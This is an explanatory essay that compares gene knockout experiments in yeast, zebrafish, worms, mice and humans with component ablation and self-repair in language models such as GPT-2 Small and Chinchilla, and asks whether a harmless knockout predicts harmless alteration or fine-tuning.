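Rich medium supplies a yeast cell with almost everything it needs. Genes for making nutrients or surviving stress are little needed there, so deleting them may have no effect until the conditions change. Geneticists later tested the yeast deletion strains in 1,144 assays with various chemicals and environmental stresses, and 97 per cent of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one assay. A measurable effect can be small, and so many assays give each strain many chances to show one. Even so, the result suggests that yeast needs nearly all of its genes for normal growth in one environment or another.

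Giaever and colleagues had already seen this with only six conditions. They found 62 strains unusually sensitive to salt, 47 of them lacking genes that nobody had linked to salt before. Another 128 strains were sensitive to alkaline medium, 100 of them to that stress alone. Even for the use of the sugar galactose, one of the best-studied processes in yeast, they found ten genes not previously known to be needed for the best growth.

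Redundancy can also depend on conditions. The related yeast genes *GPD1* and *GPD2* can look redundant in some environments, but in a medium with a high concentration of the sugar alcohol sorbitol, yeast without *GPD1* grew poorly even though it still had *GPD2*. Losing *GPD2* did not impair growth in that medium.

Giaever and colleagues compared their growth results with existing measurements of mRNA and found that few of the genes that became more active in a condition were necessary for the best growth in it. In galactose, fewer than 7 per cent of the genes that became significantly more active were necessary. The figure was 3 per cent in alkaline medium, 0.88 per cent in salt and 0.34 per cent in sorbitol. Many genes that were necessary showed no significant change in activity. Giaever and colleagues suggest that a stressed cell may switch on many genes but need only a few of them, and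 that duplicated genes may explain some of the mismatch.

The prompts in a language model ablation experiment play the same role as the growth medium in a gene knockout experiment. If removing an attention head doesn't impair French translation of short news sentences, the model may still need that head to translate contracts or poetry. A developer who trains the head because the first test showed no effect could damage an ability that the test didn't measure.

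Whether a knockout shows an effect depends on which trait researchers measure, as well as on the conditions they test. Giaever and colleagues looked at 4,401 of the viable deletion strains under a microscope and found that 673 had an abnormal shape or size, or clumped together, which measuring growth alone would not have shown.

### When other genes in the strain mask the loss

The genetic background of a deleted gene is the rest of the organism's genome. Two laboratories can delete the same gene from different strains and get different results because the strains differ at many other genes. *Genetic interaction analysis comes to the diploid human pathogen Candida albicans* notes that a single mutant's traits usually reflect both the mutation's own effect and its interactions with other genes. On this view, background effects are genetic interactions with genes that the experimenter didn't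 choose and may not have identified.

The evidence from yeast rests heavily on one genetic background. According to *Comparative functional genomic screens of three yeast deletion collections reveal unexpected effects*, 111,504 of the 146,128 phenotype records in the main yeast database, or 76 per cent, come from the standard deletion collection. The strains in this collection can't make histidine, uracil or leucine, so they need these nutrients in their food. The paper also compares the collection with two others under stress, and the comparison exposed biases that came from the way researchers had built the strains.

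The genetic background can also change after the knockout. El-Brolosy and Stainier note that yeast lacking a gene may gain further mutations that partly or fully make up for the loss. Cells with such a mutation grow faster than the rest and take over the culture, so the strain a geneticist eventually tests may differ from normal yeast at more than one gene.

In a neural network, a component's background is all the other weights, so fine-tuning those weights may make a previously unimportant head important.

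### When the cell responds to the mutation

Most of the evidence that organisms actively compensate for a lost gene comes from knockdowns, which leave the gene intact but lower the amount of its product, usually by blocking or destroying the mRNA. Zebrafish researchers often do this with morpholinos, synthetic molecules that bind to a chosen mRNA. In RNA interference, a small RNA guides the cell's machinery to destroy the matching mRNA.

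Geneticists have found many cases in which a knockdown does more harm than a knockout, even though a knockdown usually removes only part of a gene's product. El-Brolosy and Stainier list ten such genes, in organisms from yeast to humans. For example, lowering the product of the human gene *MELK* slowed the growth of several breast cancer cell lines, but mutating the gene did not. El-Brolosy and Stainier could name a likely compensating gene for only two of the ten.

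One example is the zebrafish gene *egfl7*, which is active in blood vessels. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe a 2015 study by Andrea Rossi and colleagues in which a morpholino against *egfl7* caused severe blood vessel defects, yet most *egfl7* mutants had no obvious defects. Either the morpholino was harming the fish in some other way, or the mutants had adapted.

To test whether the morpholino was toxic, Rossi and colleagues injected it into the mutants. These fish had no working *egfl7* to lose, so a toxic morpholino should still have harmed them. They developed only minor defects or none. The mutants also had higher levels of Emilins, a related group of proteins, while embryos with the knockdown did not. The most likely explanation is that losing *egfl7* damages blood vessels, and that the mutants avoid the damage at least partly by making more Emilins.

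In some cases, losing the protein itself triggers the compensation. In mice, the protein RPL22 normally limits the expression of *Rpl22l1*, the gene for a closely related protein. Without RPL22, the cell makes more of the related protein, and protein production continues normally. A knockdown should have the same effect, because it also removes the protein. Researchers have seen this with the paired genes *HDAC1* and *HDAC2*, where knocking out or knocking down either one raises the level of the other.

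Other cases must have a different trigger, because a knockdown doesn't produce the response. Rossi and colleagues found that zebrafish with a mutation in *vegfaa* made more mRNA from the related gene *vegfab*. Fish given a defective Vegfaa protein that interferes with the normal one developed defects like those of the mutants but did not make more *vegfab* mRNA. Losing the protein's function was therefore not enough to trigger the increase. Similarly, mouse cells with a mutation in β-actin made more γ-actin, and kept doing so after researchers restored the β-actin.

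Geneticists call this kind of response transcriptional adaptation. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation* (Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) summarises two models of how it works. Both start with a mutation that puts a stop signal too early in the mRNA. In one, the cell recognises and destroys the faulty mRNA, a process called nonsense-mediated decay. Small pieces of the RNA then enter the nucleus and help to change how tightly the cell packs the DNA of related genes, making those genes more active. In the other, which Ma and colleagues proposed from work on zebrafish, the faulty mRNA interacts with COMPASS, a group of proteins that places a chemical mark at the start of related genes and so raises their activity.

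Some evidence supports a role for mRNA decay. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe two mutations in the same part of a zebrafish gene, *mt2*. The mutation that led to more decay had milder effects, and suppressing decay made the effects worse. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, Serobyan and colleagues found that adaptation in two gene families required both the proteins that destroy mRNA and proteins that process small RNAs.

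But decay can't explain every mutant that seems to compensate. Buglo, Sarmiento and colleagues studied a gene whose human counterpart causes nerve and vision disorders when it fails (*Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish*, 2020). They injected gene-editing molecules into single-cell zebrafish embryos, which produced fish with different mutations in different cells. These fish had malformed motor neurons more often than the controls did, and supplying the human version of the mRNA reduced the defects. The researchers then bred a stable line in which every cell had the same mutation. When they tested the fourth generation, the mutants' motor neurons looked normal. The activity of many other genes had changed in these fish, and most of the changes were absent in the first generation. But the level of mutant mRNA had not noticeably fallen, which counts against decay as the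 trigger.

Genetic background may also explain this result. Most of the first-generation fish died before adulthood. The survivors may have carried variants of other genes that helped them survive, and passed those variants on to their offspring. Buglo and colleagues say they could not rule out this kind of selection.

The timing of a gene's loss also affects whether it does visible harm. El-Brolosy and Stainier collected cases in which mice born without a gene were healthier than mice that lost it later or in only one tissue. Mice that lacked *Sirt1* throughout the body had no obvious liver defects, but mice that lacked it only in liver cells developed fatty livers. Suddenly removing the tumour suppressor gene *Rb1* from resting cells let them start dividing again, while resting cells from mice that had never had the gene stayed at rest, at least partly because they made more of a related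 protein. The body may build up a compensating network as it develops, although influences from other tissues could explain some of the differences.

Ablating a component resembles a sudden loss, because the network's other weights stay fixed. A cell that lacks a gene can adjust gradually as it develops, but nothing similar happens in a single forward pass. A closer parallel is a network that is trained further after losing a component, as in Hassibi and Stork's pruning experiments. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for the missing one, happens immediately, without further training.

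### When the knockdown hits the wrong target

If a knockdown harms an animal but the knockout does not, the knockdown may be misleading. The molecule used for the knockdown may be toxic, or it may have off-target effects, which means it affects other genes whose mRNA resembles the target's.

Such errors could affect whole lines of research. In the 2000s, researchers used RNA interference in the brains of rat embryos to study genes that might contribute to dyslexia. They delivered a small RNA against the chosen gene to newborn neurons, then checked whether the neurons reached their proper places. The results suggested that the candidate genes guide migrating neurons, which strengthened the theory that dyslexia begins with faulty migration. In *The neuronal migration hypothesis of dyslexia*, Guidi, Velayos-Baeza and colleagues (2018) conclude that recent evidence does not support the theory,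 and they question whether the original findings are reproducible.

The usual control in those knockdown experiments was an RNA that should match no gene. It can show harm from the procedure itself, but it can't show which other genes the test RNA hits, because the two RNAs have different sequences. A better test, which Rossi and colleagues used, is to give the knockdown to a mutant that already lacks the target gene, so that any harm must come from something else.

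Scanlan and Robin ran this test on *Pinkman*, one of the two fruit fly genes whose loss was harmless. RNA interference against it killed many flies before adulthood, and survival was not significantly different in flies that already lacked a working *Pinkman*. They concluded that the deaths probably came from off-target effects, rather than from the loss of a gene that the mutants had compensated for. In one of the two lines they tested, the odds ratio was 1.67 with an interval from 0.94 to 3.0, so a moderate difference between mutant and normal flies remains possible.

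| Gene and organism | Mutant | Knockdown in normal animals or cells | Knockdown in the mutant | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *egfl7*, zebrafish | Usually no obvious defects | Severe blood-vessel defects | Minor defects or none | Mutant compensates |
| *slc25a46*, zebrafish | Normal motor neurons | Many malformed motor neurons | Far fewer malformed | Mutant compensates, or selection favoured helpful variants |
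| *Azi1*, mouse cells | Normal cilia (hair-like structures) | Fewer cilia | Cells resist the knockdown | Mutant compensates |
| *Pinkman*, fruit fly | Normal development | Some die before adulthood | Similar share die | Off-target effects |

A gene knockout can mislead by damaging another gene too. Giaever and colleagues found that deleting one little-known yeast gene made cells sensitive to high concentrations of sorbitol and salt. But the gene overlaps *GPD1*, so the deletion had probably damaged *GPD1* as well. Zero ablation of one component in a neural network can similarly disrupt other components.

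### Adaptation that does not restore function

A change in the expression of related genes doesn't always help the organism. The *vegfaa* mutants, for example, made more *vegfab* mRNA and still had defects. Fernandez-Abascal and colleagues studied this more closely in *C. elegans*, using three mutants that each lack a different part of the gene *clh-1*. This gene encodes a channel that carries chloride across cell membranes, and the worm has five related genes, *clh-2* to *clh-6*.

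Two of the mutations, *ok658* and *qa901*, create an early stop signal. The third, *qa900*, removes a large part of the gene without creating one. If faulty mRNA sets off transcriptional adaptation, only the first two should affect the related genes, and this is what the researchers found. The table gives mRNA levels as multiples of normal, along with two of the measured traits.

| Worm | *clh-2* mRNA | *clh-4* mRNA | Body | Average number of offspring |
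|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | Normal | 250 |
| *ok658* | 1.04 | 2.10 | Normal | 205 |
| *qa901* | 0.31 | 0.47 | Wider and shorter | 261 |
| *qa900* | No significant change | No significant change | Widest and shortest | 106 |

A knockdown of *clh-1* did not change the related genes either, and it altered both body shape and the number of offspring. This fits the idea that the first two mutants had partly compensated for the loss. But the related genes changed differently in those two mutants, and in *qa901* both affected genes became less active. Compensation is much harder to explain when a related gene makes less of a similar protein than when it makes more. The evidence that these changes helped the worms is only correlational, and the offspring counts in the table come from five or six worms per strain.

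The worms' sense of touch did not recover. Normal worms back away from a touch on the nose, but all three mutants responded poorly, with no significant difference between them. A researcher who only counted offspring would therefore have concluded that *qa901* worms manage well without a working *clh-1*.

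## Does a gene knockout predict what an altered or drugged gene will do?

Fine-tuning usually changes how a component behaves rather than removing it, so it is more like a mutation that alters a protein than one that deletes it. Most drugs also change what a protein does without changing its gene.

Geneticists classify variants of a gene by their effect on its protein. A loss-of-function variant leaves no working protein, as a knockout does. With a partial loss-of-function variant, the cell makes less of the protein or a version that works poorly. A gain-of-function variant makes the protein more active than normal, active at the wrong time, or able to do something new. People have two copies of most genes, so someone who loses one copy often makes about half the normal amount of protein.

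A knockout shows a trait only when the gene has no activity. An allelic series is a set of variants of one gene with effects of different strengths. Geneticists use it to estimate how a trait changes with the gene's activity, much as pharmacologists test a drug at several doses.

### When an altered gene causes a different disease

The human gene *RET* encodes a receptor, a protein on the cell surface that passes signals into the cell. When certain molecules outside the cell bind to it, two RET proteins pair up and activate each other. In an embryo, the cells that will become the gut's nerves need this signal.

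Loss-of-function variants of *RET* can cause Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the gut has no nerve cells. According to *Roles of the RET Proto-oncogene in Cancer and Development*, *RET* mutations account for about half of the cases that run in families and 10 to 20 per cent of the others. Some patients are missing all or part of one copy of the gene. In others, the protein probably misfolds and too little of it reaches the cell surface.

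Gain-of-function variants of *RET* cause multiple endocrine neoplasia type 2, an inherited syndrome of tumours in hormone-producing glands. According to *RET Proto-Oncogene*, many of these mutations make RET receptor proteins pair up without an outside signal and stay switched on. Almost all affected family members develop medullary thyroid carcinoma, a thyroid cancer, and about half develop phaeochromocytoma, a tumour usually found in the adrenal glands. *RET Signaling Pathway in Human Cancer* puts a carrier's risk of the thyroid cancer at 70 to 100 per cent by age 70.

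A researcher who knew only the effects of losing *RET* would expect bowel defects and have no reason to check the thyroid. But losing *RET* and overactivating it can sometimes have the same effect. In *Increased RET Activity Coupled with a Reduction in the RET Gene Dosage*, mice with an activating *Ret* mutation also lacked nerve cells in the gut when they had half the usual dose of the gene. The overactive receptor made the precursors of these nerve cells mature too early and migrate poorly.

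The gene *PRNP* is a better test of Prediction 2 than *RET*, because losing *RET* does visible harm. *PRNP* encodes the prion protein, and gain-of-function mutations in it cause a fatal brain disease. Minikel, Karczewski and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating drug targets through human loss-of-function genetic variation*, searched the DNA of 141,456 people for variants likely to destroy a gene's function. They estimate that about one person in 18,000 has lost one copy of *PRNP*, so such losses are more than twice as common as the mutations that cause inherited prion disease. Doctors have known of the inherited disease for decades, so they would probably have noticed if losing a copy caused an equally severe illness.

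The harm depends on where the mutation falls. If a stop signal appears within the first 144 positions of the protein's code, the cell seems to make no working protein from that copy, and nobody has identified a neurological disease in the carriers. A later stop signal can produce a shortened protein that ends up in the wrong place and causes disease. Only one person in the dataset had a stop signal after position 144, and that person had dementia.

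These data can't rule out a milder effect of losing one copy, and they don't show what happens to people who lose both. Mice seem to survive without the gene, since El-Brolosy and Stainier list mice lacking both *Prnp* and a related gene as viable. *PRNP* is therefore a strong counterexample to Prediction 2, because people appear to tolerate losing one copy but can die if one is altered.

### When a protein has two jobs

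A deletion can also make an alteration look more dangerous than it is. PI3Kγ is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. It promotes inflammation and also acts in the heart. Patrucco, Notte and colleagues (2004), in *PI3Kγ modulates the cardiac response to chronic pressure overload*, compared mice without PI3Kγ with "kinase-dead" mice, which made the protein in a form with no enzyme activity. They narrowed the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, so the heart had to pump against higher pressure.

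| | PI3Kγ deleted | Only its enzyme activity disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation | Reduced | Reduced |
| Strength of the heartbeat | Increased | Normal |
| Level of cAMP in the heart | Raised | Normal |
| Heart after narrowing of the aorta | Severe damage | No such damage |

The difference arises because PI3Kγ is also a scaffold, a protein that holds other proteins together. An enzyme called PDE3B breaks down cAMP, a signalling molecule that makes the heart beat harder. PI3Kγ holds in place another kinase, which activates PDE3B. A kinase-dead PI3Kγ can still do this, but if the whole protein is missing, PDE3B is less active and cAMP builds up.

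Disabling the enzyme may even help a heart under pressure. In *Distinct effects of leukocyte and cardiac phosphoinositide 3-kinase γ activity* (2011), kinase-dead mice developed less heart scarring after the same operation. A drug developer who had seen only the deletion results might have abandoned PI3Kγ as a target, even though a drug that blocked the enzyme but left the scaffold intact could be useful.

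The effect of the deletion also depends on the kind of stress. *Phosphoinositide 3-kinase γ-deficient mice are protected from isoproterenol-induced heart failure* reports that normal mice developed heart failure when infused with isoproterenol, a drug that stimulates the heart, while mice without PI3Kγ kept their increased heart function. In *PI3Kγ Protects from Myocardial Ischemia and Reperfusion Injury through a Kinase-Independent Pathway*, Haubner, Neely and colleagues (2010) cut off and then restored blood flow to the hearts of mice without PI3Kγ, mice with a kinase-dead form of it, and normal mice. They concluded that PI3Kγ protects the heart from this injury and doesn't need its enzyme activity to do so.

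Many other kinases also have functions that don't depend on their enzyme activity. Rauch, Volinsky and colleagues list dozens in *The secret life of kinases* (2011). For example, mice without the kinase Src develop abnormally dense bones, but a version of Src with defective enzyme activity protects them from this.

An attention head may similarly contribute to two behaviours. Ablating the head removes both contributions, but fine-tuning may change one and leave the other almost intact.

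### How well do knockouts predict the effects of drugs?

*RET*, *PRNP* and PI3Kγ are known partly because they are striking cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often deletions mislead. Drugs allow a broader comparison, and in an early one, geneticists looked at mice lacking the targets of the 100 best-selling drugs of 2001. They found that the effects of the knockouts correlated well with the drugs' known benefits. If a drug boosts its target, the knockout should have the opposite effect. For instance, mice lacking a protein called G-CSF had too few of a type of white blood cell, and doctors give patients G-CSF to raise their count of the same cells.

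That comparison started with drugs that had already succeeded, so it can't show how often a promising knockout leads to a failed drug. It also covered the drugs' intended effects, whereas Prediction 2 is about side effects.

In *Phenotypes associated with genes encoding drug targets are predictive of clinical trial side effects*, Nguyen, Born and colleagues (2019) examined 1,819 drugs with 1,046 different targets. They left out cancer drugs and very common side effects such as headache. For each drug and each of 21 categories, mostly organ systems, they checked whether variants of the target gene affected that system and whether the drug had caused side effects there. The table gives some of their results. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the genetic evidence made no difference.

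| Comparison | Side effects with a genetic link (%) | Side effects without one (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organ systems | 30.0 | 19.2 | 1.80 |
| Leaving out the organ system being treated | 22.4 | 15.6 | 1.55 |
| Hormonal system | 27.8 | 12.0 | 2.81 |
| Heart | 45.2 | 30.1 | 1.91 |
| Digestive system | 36.0 | 35.8 | 1.01 |
| Reports from patients and doctors after approval (263 drugs) | 79.1 | 74.0 | 1.32 |
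| Trial patients who received a placebo (229 drugs) | 35.9 | 29.2 | 1.36 |

A placebo can't act on the drug's target, so the placebo result means that part of the association must have another cause, such as the illnesses of the patients who joined the trials. But the association remained when Nguyen and colleagues counted only side effects that were significantly more common with the drug than with the placebo. Those side effects occurred in 19.9 per cent of cases with a genetic link and 11.6 per cent of cases without one, an odds ratio of 1.90.

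Even so, only about 30 per cent of side effects occurred in an organ system with a genetic link, so genetics failed to predict the rest. Animal tests detected 48 per cent and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Genetics added little to what developers could already predict from facts such as the disease being treated and how patients take the drug. Among drugs for conditions other than heart disease, a model without genetics had a 68 per cent chance of ranking a drug that caused heart side effects above one that didn't. Adding genetics raised this to 70 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

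One of their comparisons is directly relevant to Prediction 2. They asked whether a drug is less likely to cause a side effect in an organ system when variants of its target gene are known to affect other organ systems but not that one. The odds of a side effect were 9 per cent lower than for drugs with no genetic information on some or all of their targets, so the absence of a genetic effect was very weak evidence of safety.

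The genetic evidence in this test included variants of every kind, not only knockouts, and Nguyen and colleagues usually couldn't tell whether a variant raised or lowered the gene's activity. They counted a match if the gene and the drug affected the same organ system, even in opposite ways. For example, drugs that block the enzyme acetylcholinesterase can slow the heart, while the genetic studies had linked the enzyme's gene to a fast heartbeat. *Systematic identification of proteins that elicit drug side effects* used data from knockout mice for 89 drug targets and also counted opposite effects as support. These studies are better evidence that a knockout can identify the part of the body at risk than that it can predict the effect there.

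### People born without a working gene

Geneticists call people who have lost both copies of a gene human knockouts. Studying them helps predict drug effects because it avoids the differences between mice and humans, but they are rare. Minikel and colleagues estimate that a typical gene is knocked out in about six people per billion in populations where parents are seldom related, and in about five per million among people whose parents are second cousins or closer. The rate is higher in the second group because related parents are more likely to both pass on the same rare variant.

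In *Exome sequencing and analysis of 44,028 British South Asians enriched for high autozygosity* (2026), Kim, DeBoever and colleagues studied British Bangladeshi and Pakistani adults, many of whom have related parents. They found human knockouts for 2,991 genes. Among 3,324 drugs that block their targets, those whose target genes had human knockouts were about 2.2 times as likely to get past phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety.

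This is some of the best evidence for Prediction 2. If people can live to adulthood without a gene, blocking its protein seems safer on average. The result doesn't show that any particular drug is safe, and getting past phase 1 is a much weaker standard than causing no side effects.

In the same study, some people's health closely matched the results of drug trials. One person with no intact copy of *IGF1R* had very high blood sugar despite taking three diabetes medicines at their maximum doses, and high blood sugar is also a known side effect of two antibody drugs that block the protein this gene encodes. Four people had lost both copies of *HSD17B13*, a gene that might have mattered for fertility. Three of them were women who had had successful pregnancies, and early trials of drugs targeting *HSD17B13* had found no major reproductive problems. But with so few people, other genes or chance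 could explain any one person's health.

A harmful knockout is a poor reason to reject a drug target. Minikel and colleagues compared the targets of 383 approved drugs with 17,604 human genes. For each gene, they divided the number of loss-of-function variants found in the population by the number expected from mutation rates. A low ratio suggests that natural selection has removed these variants, so the gene is probably important. The ratio averaged 44 per cent for drug targets and 52 per cent for all genes.

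For genes that cause severe disease when one copy fails, the average ratio was 12.8 per cent. Nineteen per cent of the drug targets had a lower ratio, and most of those were targets of drugs that inhibit the protein. They included the targets of statins and aspirin, which millions of people take for years, even though knocking out both copies of the gene for either target kills mice.

### When is a deletion a good guide?

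How well a knockout predicts the effect of a mutation or drug depends most on whether that mutation or drug also reduces the gene's activity. The advantage that Kim and colleagues found for genes with human knockouts appeared only for drugs that block their targets. If the knockouts had simply identified genes that are safe to tamper with, drugs that activate their targets should have benefited too. A knockout is a much better model of an inhibitor than of a gain-of-function mutation such as those in *RET* and *PRNP*.

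The dose must be similar as well. Kim and colleagues found two people with no working copy of *SLC10A2*, which encodes a protein that transports bile acids. Their LDL cholesterol was 56 and 80 mg/dl lower than that of similar people with both copies intact. Halving that effect would predict a drop of roughly 30 to 40 mg/dl in people who had lost one copy, but their LDL was only about 2 mg/dl lower, a difference well within chance. Drugs that inhibit the protein lowered LDL by 13 to 27 mg/dl in trials, so the knockout predicted the direction of their effect but overstated its size.

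The effect of losing a gene also depends on which tissues lose it and when. Loss of *Sirt1* harmed mouse livers only when it was confined to liver cells. Drugs differ from inherited deletions in both ways, since they reach some tissues more than others and patients usually start taking them after their organs have formed. Minikel and colleagues suggest this is one reason adults can tolerate drugs against proteins that are essential to an embryo.

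Finally, a knockout is a good guide to an alteration only if both affect the same function of the gene. Deleting PI3Kγ was a good guide to what its enzyme activity does in inflammation, but a poor guide to how losing only that activity would affect the heart.

The genetic evidence therefore agrees with the formulas for ablation and training, which are most alike when fine-tuning weakens what a component already does. Training a component to do something new is most like a gain-of-function mutation, so a harmless knockout is weak evidence that the training will be harmless.

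## Do language models compensate when a component is removed?

When one component of a language model is ablated, later components often change their outputs, which recovers some of the lost behaviour. This is called self-repair. Researchers first noticed it in a small model completing sentences about two people.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Their main measure was the answer margin, the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

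Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two negative name-mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads limit the loss when the model makes a mistake.

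To check whether they had missed any name movers, the researchers knocked out all three they had found, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads were now raising the logit for "Mary", and the researchers named the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally and two mostly copied "John".

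*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a set-up with a lower starting margin. Removing the three name movers changed the margin by only 0.28, about 11 per cent of its original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

The name movers may not be safe to retrain, even though knocking them out causes only a small drop. A developer who relied on Prediction 2 could miss this risk. These three heads are the main source of the answer whenever they are working. If training on some other task led them to copy the wrong name, they would push the output towards "John", and the backups would have to overcome that push as well as replace what was missing. Neither paper tested this, but the knockout result doesn't rule it out.

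Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step. A model trained that way would benefit from having backups.

### The Hydra effect

Self-repair doesn't require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2.

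Researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named player plays, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with all other layers' outputs unchanged. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let every later layer recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should usually be at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers use.

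Two kinds of change explained the gap. First, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Second, some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, an effect the researchers call erasure. These layers lowered it less after the researchers ablated an attention layer that had been raising it.

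In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance in how later layers changed, and almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less. Compensation was harder to measure in the early layers, which have little direct effect. The last layers have few layers after them that could respond.

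It is unclear why training would produce this compensation, since nobody ablates a model in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training steps occasionally break a component, so training would favor networks that still work without it, but they did not test this.

### Repair is partial and noisy

The early evidence came from narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single attention heads on general text, using up to a million tokens from a standard training dataset. They defined self-repair as

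$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many attention heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. It ranged from almost none to overcorrection by later components, where the model predicted the right token more confidently without the head than with it.

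Part of the repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size before the transformer computes its logits. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. If the divisor falls from 1.02 to 1, a remaining logit of 15 rises by 0.3, which could offset much of the removed head's contribution even if no other component changes its output.

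Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of an ablated head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat the figure as a rough guide, because the fractions were so erratic that they had to cap them between 0 and 100 per cent. The type of ablation also affects the result. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, layer normalisation's divisor shrank on 91 per cent of the tokens examined under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

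They also traced erasure, in which a later component cancels part of a head's effect, to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In the last MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that did most to repair the loss of one head often restored at least 10 per cent of that head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested.

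Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is tolerable for finding circuits, because a few heads are usually far more important than the rest and still stand out after losing some of their score. This somewhat eases the concern for Prediction 1, which is about components with high scores. It helps Prediction 2 much less, because a developer looking for components that are safe to train starts at the bottom of the ranking, where even partial repair could make a moderately important head look irrelevant.

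Some abilities don't seem to have a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits that process whether something is alive, removed each one from the map of connections in its model, and repeated the search on the remaining connections. In all four models, the second search found no working compact replacement. This doesn't rule out a backup that is spread across the model, or one that another search method would find.

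An ability can also survive an ablation because other components were already doing the same work. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict what followed it. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five clearest induction heads removed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the measured gain from this ability, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating 443 related heads removed 97.1 per cent, while ablating the same number of other heads removed 2.9 per cent. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads do not trigger self-repair. That impression and the partial losses from ablating five heads both make sense if the ability is spread over many heads and the remaining heads work as they did before.

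### The dose law

A knockout shows what a component does before and after a loss, but not how it responds to a partial loss. A backup head might switch on only once the loss is large enough, or it might respond in proportion to any loss. Ahmad and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing a signal in steps.

They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they called the core, that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With $m$ as their midpoint and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, they set the neuron to

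$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose, where +1 is the normal signal and −1 is the opposite one. By this formula, an ordinary knockout can overshoot. If a neuron's activation is 10 on a true statement and 6 on its partner, then $m = 8$ and $\Delta = -4$. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4, far past −1. Even mean ablation, which is neutral on average when the reference texts are balanced, reached a dose of magnitude 5.1 on some pairs.

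At each dose, they measured the contributions of directions in later parts of the network. A direction is smaller than a head. It is a single neuron, or one channel or pattern in the output of a head or MLP layer, together with the fixed vector it adds to the stream. To measure a direction's contribution, they replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement when the core was set to the mirror-image dose, then recorded how far the answer margin fell. The contribution is positive if the direction supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it.

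Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution $E$ of a direction $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly it responds to the core. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, the direction passes the core's signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, it works against the core and they call it a counterweight. One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an own value of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398, which gives these contributions:

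| Dose | Signal from the core | Contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −0.79 |
| 0 | None either way | −0.39 |
| −1 | For the opposite answer | About 0 |

This neuron opposes the right answer in the intact model. When the core's signal weakens, the neuron opposes the answer less, so a researcher who knocked out the core would see the neuron's contribution rise and might call it a backup. Ahmad and colleagues say that this is all the neuron does, and that compensation is just a weakening of opposition already present in the intact model.

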